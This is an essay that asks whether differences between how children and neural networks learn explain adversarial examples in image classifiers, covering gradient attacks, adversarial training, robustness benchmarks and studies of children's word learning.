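# Human learning, machine learning and adversarial examples: how far the comparison holds

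## The comparison between learners and the errors it is asked to explain

Children and artificial neural networks can both learn to name things from examples. A parent points at a dog and says "dog", and an engineer gives a network a photograph labelled "dog". After enough examples, both can name dogs they have not seen before. But a network can misname a picture after changes too small for people to notice. If someone takes a photograph of a dog that the network names correctly and shifts the colours of its pixels by tiny, carefully chosen amounts, people still see the same dog, but the network labels it "cat", often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

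More than a decade of work has not eliminated these errors. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still describe networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision. Children plainly learn differently from networks, but whether that difference explains why small changes fool networks is a separate question, and the answer could be no.

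### How a network learns a label

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, liken the parameters to knobs that set how the machine turns inputs into outputs. When the input is a photograph, the network receives a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, with the parameters as weights, and applies a simple rule to it, usually replacing a negative sum with zero. The last layer produces one score for each category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. In the review's example, a photograph of a Samoyed, a white and rather wolf-like dog, scores 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon", 2.7 for "Pomeranian"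 and 0.4 for "white wolf".

Before training, the scores are close to meaningless. Supervised learning means adjusting the system until its outputs match labels that come with the training examples, and it proceeds by small steps. Suppose the network receives a photograph with the label "dog" and, once a standard formula has turned its scores into probabilities, gives "dog" a probability of 0.2. A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which comes to 1.61 in this case and would be 0.11 if the probability were 0.9. The training program then works out, for every parameter separately, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. The list of these rates is the gradient. The program obtains it by working backwards from the output layer to the input, a procedure called backpropagation.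 Finally it moves each parameter *w* a short way against its own rate:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the loss and α is a small step size. For example, if α is 0.01, a parameter of 0.500 with a rate of 2 becomes 0.480. Updating every parameter this way should slightly lower the loss on the same photograph.

That is one step of gradient descent. In practice, the program averages the gradient over a handful of images at a time and repeats the step until the average loss stops falling. It then checks the network on a test set of images that were not used in training. Good results on the test set justify saying that the network has learned something rather than just stored the training images.

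The loss in this loop depends only on the network's answers to the unaltered training photographs, so a network can reach a low loss while giving absurd answers to images that differ very slightly from each of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out early, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that ordinary supervised training does not specify that the learned function must resist such changes, so anyone who wants resistance has to build it into the procedure.

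A good classifier has to respond to some tiny differences between pictures and ignore some very large ones. LeCun and colleagues point out that two Samoyeds in different poses and places can differ enormously, pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on the same background can be very close. The labels specify which pictures belong together, and training adjusts the network's parameters to fit them. An adversarial example contains a small change that should not affect the network's answer but does.

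### What counts as an adversarial example

The formal definition has two parts. Let *x* be an image whose correct category is *c\**, and let *p(c | x)* be the probability that the network gives to category *c*. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the pixel values, such that

$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon .$$

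The left-hand condition requires the network's top answer for the altered image to be wrong. The right-hand condition keeps the size of the change within a perturbation budget, ε, and *p* specifies how size is measured. The most common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker can alter every value in the image, but none by more than ε.

Salvatore and colleagues use this measure with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change any value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. The corresponding score, robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which no δ within this limit causes an error. Researchers cannot try every δ, so they run several strong attacks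 and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A published figure is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack may lower it. One standard network in their study classified 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

Definitions in words usually include a human observer, but the formula does not. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, describes an original, such as a picture of a panda, and an altered copy that seems identical to the human eye. The formula instead limits the size of the change to a budget, ε, and how well this limit matches human perception depends on the value chosen. Salvatore and colleagues say only that the budget "often" makes the change imperceptible.

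Goodfellow and colleagues offered one principled way to set the budget, the largest change allowed to any colour value. A file with 256 levels per colour value discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, they changed values by about one such step. A budget of 8/255 is eight times larger, so the storage argument doesn't justify it. For handwritten digits, the same researchers allowed changes of 0.25, a quarter of the distance from black to white. Changes of that size are easy to see, but the researchers defended them on the grounds that people still read the digits without difficulty.

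"Imperceptible" can mean either that people cannot see the change or that they can see it but would still give the original answer. For a comparison with children, the answer is what matters, because the task was to say "dog". In most of this work, researchers have judged the images by eye or reused an earlier value of ε instead of measuring what people answer.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013. They had expected a network that performed well on new photographs to give the same answer after tiny changes, because such changes cannot alter what a photograph shows. Instead, they could reliably find tiny changes that altered the answer. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the altered images were indistinguishable from the originals by eye. Goodfellow and colleagues list two further findings that matter for any explanation.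 The same altered image often misled other networks with a different design or different training pictures. The weakness also appeared in shallow classifiers, which have no stack of layers, so depth cannot be the whole cause.

### Reasoning from one learner to the other

People who compare a child with a network are usually arguing by analogy. They reason that because two things are alike in certain known respects, a further feature of the first plausibly belongs to the second too (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, 2013). Mary Hesse called the known likenesses in such an argument the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the points still undecided the neutral analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Models in Science* illustrates these with the billiard-ball model of a gas. Balls and gas molecules both have mass, but only the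 balls have colour, and whether the two have the same scattering cross section is undecided. Hesse's neutral analogies are useful to science because they give researchers something to investigate.

The child and the network are both given examples with names, change as a result, and go on to name new cases. They differ, among other things, in how many examples they need. The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2017) wrote in *Making AI More Human* that her five-year-old grandson could learn from one or two examples, while networks of the time often needed millions. It is not yet known whether the network has acquired the same concept as the child, so that it would sort pictures as the child does far beyond the ones anybody has checked.

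Counting likenesses will not settle that. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants, since like the earth they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These likenesses were real, but they were weak evidence because Reid knew too little about what life depends on. Hesse required a causal connection between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known difference in anything essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the causal demand arguably too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning, based on twelve likenesses between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, without knowing of a cause that connected them. But he ended by asking for the experiment. Researchers can experiment on networks by altering one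 part of the training and running it again, so they have little reason to rely on resemblance alone.

People draw two opposite conclusions from the comparison. The first is that networks acquire our concepts because they learn from examples, as children do. Few researchers say this outright. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes a "brain-inspired paradigm" in which a system learns representations from data by modifying its connections, which is a claim only about method. Researchers tend to assume the stronger conclusion in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that it was popular in computer vision to treat the distance between two images inside a network as a measure of how different they look to people. That works only if the network has organised images roughly as human vision does, and a pair of images that look the same to people but that the network puts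 in different categories is a direct counterexample.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the errors, arguing that networks must learn differently because small changes fool them but not people. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that such classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. Gopnik instead used the difference to explain the errors, writing that slips occur "because the computer software reasons differently", as when a network takes a random blur for a cat. Salvatore and colleagues recently gave a much more exact version of this explanation. They measure the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a category, find it vastly larger than the set of natural images people would put there, and trace adversarial examples to the mismatch.

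The errors show that a network can score well on a test set without having the human concept. They are weaker evidence about learning, because a difference between the trained network and a person could have come from the labels, the images, the architecture, the loss or the absence of any pressure towards stability. The 2014 paper attributes the weakness to networks behaving too much like simple weighted sums over a great many inputs, which is quite different from failing to grasp concepts. If that is right, a system could learn as a child does and still be vulnerable, provided it ended up computing that kind of sum.

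### What a difference in learning must do to explain the errors

A proposed difference has to pass three tests before it counts as an explanation of the vulnerability.

A difference between children and networks can explain adversarial errors only if it is real, which is harder to establish than it sounds. Whether children need one example where networks need millions depends on what counts as an example. A child who watches a dog cross a room may hear one label but sees a long run of changing views, while a network in ordinary supervised training receives a label with every still picture. The difference must also be something that one learner has and the other lacks. Adversarial training, which keeps adding newly attacked images to the training examples, makes networks more resistant. But children aren't brought up on images computed to mislead them either, so the lack of such training cannot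 be what sets networks apart from children.

A proposed feature can explain the vulnerability only if changing it in networks changes how vulnerable they are, as measured with a strong attack and without a loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on handwritten digits. It bears on the proposal that children are robust because their vision is noisy, while networks train on clean images. A network with ordinary training got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. This was one simple attack on one easy task, and a stronger attack might have undone much of the gain. Still, the contrast counts against the noise proposal, at least for this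 sort of noise, even if children's vision is noisy.

The comparison also requires that people resist the attack under a comparable test. Otherwise there may be no gap between people and networks for a difference in learning to explain. The usual evidence is that images that fool a network do not fool people, but the attacker computed those images from the network's own parameters and gradients. No one can measure the corresponding quantities in a human brain and use them to compute a perturbation against it. Salvatore and colleagues allow for this. After saying that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, they add "or at least the perturbations that fool neural networks do *not* fool humans". This second claim is much weaker, and experiments that show people such images under tight time limits, or build images to mislead people, bear on how much weaker it is.

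## How an imperceptible change is found and why it works

An attacker with a copy of the finished network uses the same calculation as the training program, but keeps the parameters fixed and carries backpropagation one stage further, to the pixels. This gives the rate at which the loss on the correct label would rise if each colour value in the photograph increased. The attacker then changes the pixels to raise the loss. Researchers call this a white-box attack because it relies on the model's parameters and gradients.

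### One step, or many

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, *x* for the image, *y* for its correct label, and ∇ₓ*L* for the list of rates. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so a colour value goes up by ε if its rate is positive and down by ε if its rate is negative, whatever the rate's size. Because the budget limits each value separately, leaving some values unchanged doesn't allow larger changes to others. If the loss kept changing at these rates, changing every value by the full ε in this way would raise it as far as the budget allows.

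On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, this one step made a network misclassify 87.15% of the test images, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

The loss of a deep network does not rise in a straight line, so a rate that holds at the original photograph may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking shorter steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

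$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α. The projection, Π, returns any colour value that has moved more than ε from where it started to that limit. In a typical recent set-up, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), ε is 8/255 and the attack takes ten steps of 2/255. Without the projection, those steps could move a value by 20/255.

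A search like this could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested for this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but reached very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated, more damaging perturbations might exist.

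### Why tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier that computes a single weighted sum. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "dog" if the total is positive. The usual formula for turning a total *s* into a probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a photograph with a total of +3 is classified as "dog" with 95% confidence.

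Now the attacker changes every colour value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Values with a positive weight go down and values with a negative weight go up. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00004, but all of them push the same way:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

The score falls from +3 to about −2.9, and the classifier's confidence in "dog" falls from 95% to 5%.

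Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, about half the changes raise the score, the other half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The typical net change grows with the square root of the number of values, and here it is √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015. The aligned change moves the score 388 times as far, although nobody could tell it from the noise by eye. Goodfellow and colleagues used this cancellation to explain why training on noisy digits had barely protected their network, since nearly all the training noise was harmless.

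Such a faint pattern can outweigh the photograph because the photograph's colour values, though more than a hundred times larger than the changes, don't line up with the weights. If a typical value is half the full range and the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, most of the photograph's contributions cancel too, and its score will usually be within a few points of zero. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside another one.

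If there are *n* inputs and the average size of a weight is *m*, the aligned change moves the score by ε*mn*. The budget ε stays the same as *n* grows, so an attacker can move the score further when there are more pixels. Engineers usually give a unit smaller starting weights when it has more inputs. With the standard choice, the shift still grows, but with the square root of *n* instead of *n*.

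This calculation doesn't depend on where the weights came from. So if the linear account is right, a difference in learning matters only when it produces a different kind of function.

### What the linear account leaves open

A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough to one, because engineers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. As evidence, they pointed to the success of their one-step attack, which treats the network as linear. They also tried a network whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It still got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. They could not train deeper networks of this general type to fit even the training images well.

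*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account's basic assumption directly. A network whose units replace negative sums with zero is exactly linear within small regions of image space, with a different linear rule in each region. Read strictly, the linear account implies that a photograph and its attacked copy lie in the same region. The paper found that they did not, and that the path between them was markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. It concluded that this falsifies the assumption, which seems right for the strict version. The result does not rule out a looser version, because a path can cross many regions while the slope changes only a little at each border.

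The account shows that nearly linear functions are easy to fool, but I think its larger gap is that it doesn't show why training has to end up with one. A network with a hidden layer can represent functions that resist small changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out. One rival explanation, from *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), is the angle of the boundary between categories. Others are predictive patterns that a small change can reverse, and the enormous set of images that a network assigns to each category.

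A theorem published in February 2026 bears on how much training has to do with adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that in a random convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, a single gradient step changes the answer with probability at least 95%. The paper measures the step's length as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For most images, this length is about that of the image itself divided by √*d*, where *d* is the number of input values. For 150,528 values, that is roughly a quarter of one per cent of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design.

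The outline of the proof is short. There are two categories, and the sign of a single output decides between them. With high probability:

- the output for the original image is no larger than some number *a*, ignoring its sign;
- the slope at that image is at least *C*;
- the slope changes by no more than *C*/3 anywhere within a distance of 2*a*/*C*.

So the slope stays above 2*C*/3 over that whole distance, and moving the input 2*a*/*C* against the output changes the output by at least 4*a*/3, which is more than *a*, so its sign flips. The third point is a form of the linear account's assumption, proved here for a particular class of networks.

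The theorem also assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that layers do not widen much from one to the next, and that the activation rule is smooth, which excludes the common rule of replacing negative sums with zero. Its most important assumption is that the weights are random, as they are before training. An untrained network's output starts near zero, so a small push can flip it, but training moves the outputs for photographs away from zero. The theorem therefore shows that a network can have the weakness before it has seen any labels, but it does not prove that trained networks are vulnerable. For a comparison with children, the useful question may be why ordinary training fails to remove the weakness, rather than how training creates it.

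### Images that fool networks they were not made for

An attacker without access to a network's parameters can compute a perturbation on a different network and hope that it carries over. This often works, and is called transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on handwritten digits from different random starting points and averaged their answers. The combined error rate was 91.1% when perturbations were aimed at all twelve networks together, and still 87.9% when they were aimed at only one.

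Networks also tend to give the same wrong answer. When a deep network and a shallow classifier both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine digits, the figure would be about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained on the same task arrive at similar weights, so changing an image in a direction that misleads one model also misleads the others. They accepted that this did not explain every shared mistake, and researchers have since proposed other causes, including features that overlap inside a network.

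Transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks. It classified 64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under transferred attacks, but only 46% when the attacker used the network's own gradients. An image computed on a network and shown to a person is only a transferred attack.

### Training a network to resist

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

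$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that most increases this network's loss on this image. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it lowers the average loss on the altered images. The program takes a batch of photographs, runs projected gradient descent against the current network, and updates the parameters on the altered photographs with their original labels. It then repeats the attack on the next batch, because the old perturbations no longer suit the changed network. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

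If the program could always find the worst allowed perturbation of an image, a low enough loss on it would guarantee that no allowed perturbation of that image fools the network. But projected gradient descent only finds a high-loss perturbation, with no proof that it is the worst one, so in practice there is no such guarantee.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) compares ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Under a 40-step attack, a network with ordinary training classified 11.55% of the images correctly, and one with full adversarial training classified 38.02% correctly. Accuracy on unaltered images was lower with full adversarial training, at 78.73% compared with 89.27%. Attacking only the quarter of each training batch closest to being misclassified gave slightly higher accuracy than full adversarial training on both attacked images (40.25%) and unaltered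 images (79.32%), with about half the attack computation. Ordinary and adversarial training used human labels for the same ten categories, so learning from labels does not by itself determine how vulnerable a network will be. The choice of loss also makes a large difference.

### Why weak attacks flatter a network

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score may reflect a strong defence or simply a weak attack. Some defences make the gradient uninformative, so an attack that follows it misses harmful perturbations that still exist.

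AutoAttack, the standard test, reduces this risk by combining four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries changes and checks their effect on the output, which helps against defences that hide the gradient.

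The difference shows up even on well-defended networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. One scored 46.5% under projected gradient descent with 100 steps and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The strongest of the four scored 63.9% and 62.3%. These gaps are modest because the networks' resistance is real. The gap could be far larger for a new defence that nobody has tried hard to break.

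In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute this vulnerability to the usual practice of training all layers together by backpropagation. They instead train one layer at a time, pulling images of the same category together and pushing different categories apart, and describe this as more biologically plausible. On small greyscale images, their networks kept more of their accuracy under attack than a network trained the usual way. If this result holds up, it would be the sort of evidence the comparison needs, because it would show that changing how a network learns can make it harder to fool. But their main experiments used the one-step method and random noise as attacks, and I would want to see the result under AutoAttack before giving it much weight.

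AutoAttack has limits as well. Scionis and colleagues assembled alternative combinations of attacks that search for the smallest harmful perturbation. When they measured size by the largest change to any value, these combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences. They also found that rankings depend on ε, the maximum perturbation size allowed. When they varied ε, all ten ImageNet networks they ranked moved by at least two places.

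### How robust networks are now

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 entries with ordinary networks. These were the leading figures in July 2026, in per cent:

| Test images | Budget ε | Most robust network, under attack | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
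|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.0 |

The best listed network still fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. The ImageNet figure is for a budget half as large, so the two rows aren't directly comparable.

The last column somewhat overstates the accuracy lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary networks often have a different design from the robust ones. When Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy on unaltered images was still 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. Adversarial training makes networks much harder to fool, but it usually makes them worse at classifying unaltered images.

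The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and all three leaders in the table use the same method. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes it as an adjustment to a network that has already finished adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a 50-step attack from 76.36% to 78.21%. The adjusted network's AutoAttack score in the table is 75.28%, so a single attack again gave a higher score.

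The leaderboard's ImageNet figure is also below the highest on record. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% under AutoAttack with the same budget, 11.4 points above the previous best. Their network had a billion parameters, five times as many as the largest earlier ones, and trained on a collection of more than a billion web images. To save compute, they trained mostly on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks.

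Scale without adversarial training also seems to help, at least against visible changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on images with easily visible changes, such as overlaid geometric patterns and altered styles. Ten times as much training data was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a fall of about 13. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two effects. The attacks used no gradients and had no limit on ε, so the study is weak evidence about imperceptible changes. Still, it gives little support to the idea that networks are fooled mainly because they have seen too few pictures.

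Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much scale improves robustness to small perturbations. They adversarially trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, using up to 300 million artificially generated images. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 percentage points above the previous record. Curves fitted to the results level off near 90%. Reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This projection assumes 2024 training methods, and better methods could change it a great deal.

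In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack is also about 90%. In roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted, so a person who correctly says what it now looks like is marked wrong.

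## Learning from labels in children and in networks

The robust networks on RobustBench learned from pictures that each had one category label. Children do not get labels this regularly, so the labels are an obvious possible explanation for why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. If labels cause the vulnerability, networks that learn without them should be harder to fool.

### The teaching signal

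ImageNet's standard training set contains about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, or roughly 1,280 per category. Each photograph has one fixed label. A picture labelled "Samoyed" may also show a sofa and a garden, but only "Samoyed" counts as correct when the loss is calculated. In a common set-up, the training program goes through the whole collection 90 times, correcting the network after every 256 photographs. The network is therefore corrected about 5,000 times per pass and 450,000 times in all.

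A child hears names at irregular moments. A parent says "look, a dog" while a dog, a lead and a pavement are all in view, and the sound of the word doesn't indicate whether it means the animal, its colour or its running. Most of what the child sees goes unnamed. If the child guesses wrong without saying so, nobody can correct the guess.

Children spend months looking at things before they start to learn from hearing them named. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day gets about 3,600 hours of visual experience in a year. Once children begin to speak, they learn words quickly, by one common estimate nine or ten a day until they leave school.

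### How children work out what a word means

Psychologists use the term fast mapping for a child's first rough guess at a word's meaning after hearing it once or twice. In the classic study, *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978), Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a nursery teacher ask three- and four-year-olds for the "chromium" tray, not the blue one, when the only other tray was olive green. About a week later, many of the children still knew something about the word, such as that it named a colour, though often not which colour.

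A child's memory of a new word can be fragile. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast Mapping but Poor Retention by 24-Month-Old Infants*, found that two-year-olds could pick out the right unfamiliar object when they heard a new word, but had generally forgotten the link five minutes later. They remembered it better when the experimenter also held up the object and named it. So a child can start learning a word from one example, but probably needs more to master it.

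Children can also learn a word by combining evidence from several ambiguous namings. Suppose a child hears "ball" and "bat" while looking at both objects, and later hears "ball" and "dog" while looking at a ball and a dog. Neither occasion settles the meaning of "ball", but only the ball was there both times. In *Infants Rapidly Learn Word-Referent Mappings via Cross-Situational Statistics*, Smith and Yu (2008) showed 12- and 14-month-olds two objects at a time while a voice spoke two made-up words, with no hint about which word went with which object. After less than four minutes, the infants looked longer at the object that had consistently accompanied a word.

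The shape bias also helps children learn nouns. It is the tendency to classify by shape when shape and other cues point to different categories. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), Landau, Smith and Jones gave a made-up name to an unfamiliar object and asked which other objects had the same name. Young children and adults mostly chose objects of the same shape, even when the size or texture differed. A child with this bias can rule out most possible meanings of a new noun after hearing it once.

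Adults can even learn categories from examples that only partly belong to them, as Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues showed with 70 people in *Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?*. Each participant saw stick-figure models of two dinosaurs with invented genetic results, such as 25% Species 1, 50% Species 2 and 25% Species 3. They never saw a pure member of most of these species. They then judged which species each new figure was closest to. People who had seen the same percentages agreed with one another 68% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

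The percentages are soft labels, which spread an item's membership over several categories, whereas an ImageNet label is hard and assigns the item to just one. Malaviya and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a network learned to recognise all ten handwritten digits from five artificial images with soft labels. A program had built those images from a much larger collection, so they carried far more information than five ordinary examples. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how much information a learner has received.

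### Supervision and prior knowledge in children

Hernandez-Garcia (2020) argues in *Rethinking supervised learning* that the usual contrast, in which networks need supervision and children do not, misdescribes both. Parents point at things and name them, and they tend to teach "dog" before breeds. Adults who want to learn to identify birds or speak a foreign language look for an expert or a dictionary. The environment also provides learning signals. What reaches the eye changes slowly, so two successive views probably show the same thing, and sight usually agrees with sound and touch. Hernandez-Garcia also compares evolution to a long period of earlier training, with natural selection as the supervisor.

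The same essay plays down how well people generalise. Turning a picture over is a simple change, yet most people are bad at recognising upside-down faces, probably because they rarely see faces that way up. With enough practice, people can become expert at telling apart "Greebles", a family of objects invented for experiments. Both findings suggest that human vision is robust where people have had relevant experience.

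Hernandez-Garcia points out that networks trained without human labels still depend on human choices, such as which changes to a picture they should ignore. By a well-known theorem, no learning algorithm beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm therefore succeeds on real problems only if its assumptions suit them, and Hernandez-Garcia concludes that purely unsupervised learning is "an illusion".

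The argument works well against the idea that children learn from almost nothing. But it defines "supervision" so broadly that the word covers nearly every source of knowledge and no longer distinguishes one learner from another. Children and networks still differ in the number, timing and ambiguity of the labels they receive. The argument is useful because it divides "how children learn" into parts that engineers can add to a network one at a time. Hernandez-Garcia cites work in which networks became more robust to attack after researchers built properties of the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing in the brain, into the networks' first layers. This change copied inherited structure and did not involve changing the labels.

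Many cognitive scientists accept that children bring a lot to learning, but think the important part is knowledge of how objects and people behave. At two months, infants already expect objects to persist and to move along continuous paths. Well before school, they treat people as having goals. On this view, a child who meets a scooter builds a small causal model of it, in which wheels roll, a platform carries the rider and handlebars steer, rather than storing a pattern of pixels with a name attached. The child can then learn a lot from one example, because most of the parts are already familiar.

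Handwriting provides the best evidence for this position. People who see one example of an unfamiliar character can recognise it in other people's writing, write new versions of it and divide it into strokes. One computer program represented each character as a procedure for making pen strokes. It recognised new characters from a single example as well as people did, and better than the deep networks of the mid-2010s.

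Another example from that period is Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, a network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Later networks overtook the professional, but they also needed hundreds of hours. Critics replied that the comparison was unfair because the professional brought a lifetime of experience to the game. Supporters of the causal-model view agreed that the professional had this advantage, and said their point was that people learn new tasks quickly by building on what they already know.

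A learner of this kind might well resist adversarial examples. No pen stroke leaves a faint pattern over the whole page, so a model built from strokes should not respond to one. But this is a conjecture, because the evidence for causal models concerns how fast people learn and how flexibly they use what they know, and a system could be good at both and still be easy to fool.

### Children and networks on the same task

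Most comparisons of children with networks combine results from different experiments. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, gave children and a network nearly the same task. They tested 24 children aged five to seven over video calls and trained an 18-layer convolutional network 20 times, each time with a different random seed.

Each child learned six made-up categories, with names such as "modi" and "zorg". Membership depended on size, shape or surface pattern. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. The experimenter labeled one, three or all six of the pairs, saying, for example, "These are both modis" or "Only this is a modi". For the rest, the experimenter just said "Look at these!" The child then had to pick out the modis among twelve new objects, six of which belonged to the category.

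Qiu and Leong also varied alignment, meaning how easily a learner can match up the two objects in a pair. In high-alignment pairs, a modi and a non-modi differed only in the feature that mattered. In low-alignment pairs they differed in other ways too, and two modis might share a colour that had nothing to do with being a modi. The mean scores, in per cent, were as follows:

| Defining feature | Alignment | Children, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 1 label | Network, 6 labels |
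|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | High | 69 | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Size | Low | 56 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| Shape | High | 100 | 96 | 53 | 80 |
| Shape | Low | 79 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Pattern | High | 100 | 100 | 68 | 90 |
| Pattern | Low | 81 | 82 | 72 | 93 |

Size was the hardest feature for the children but the easiest for the network, which did worst on shape. Averaged over the other conditions, children scored 22 percentage points higher on shape than on size. They scored about 20 points lower overall when alignment was low, but the effect on shape alone was not statistically significant. Extra labels did not reliably change the children's scores. For the network, extra labels improved performance on patterns, and on shape when alignment was high. With low alignment, the network stayed near 60% on shape however many labels it had.

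These differences are real, but the two tasks were less alike than they look. When a pair had no label, the network, unlike the children, still received a signal for whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The network also went through the training pairs 200 times. The children's score was based on how many of the six true members they picked, so a child who picked everything would get 100%, while the network's score was based on correct answers for both members and non-members. With 24 children spread over 18 combinations of feature, alignment and labels, each figure in the table is based on about eight children.

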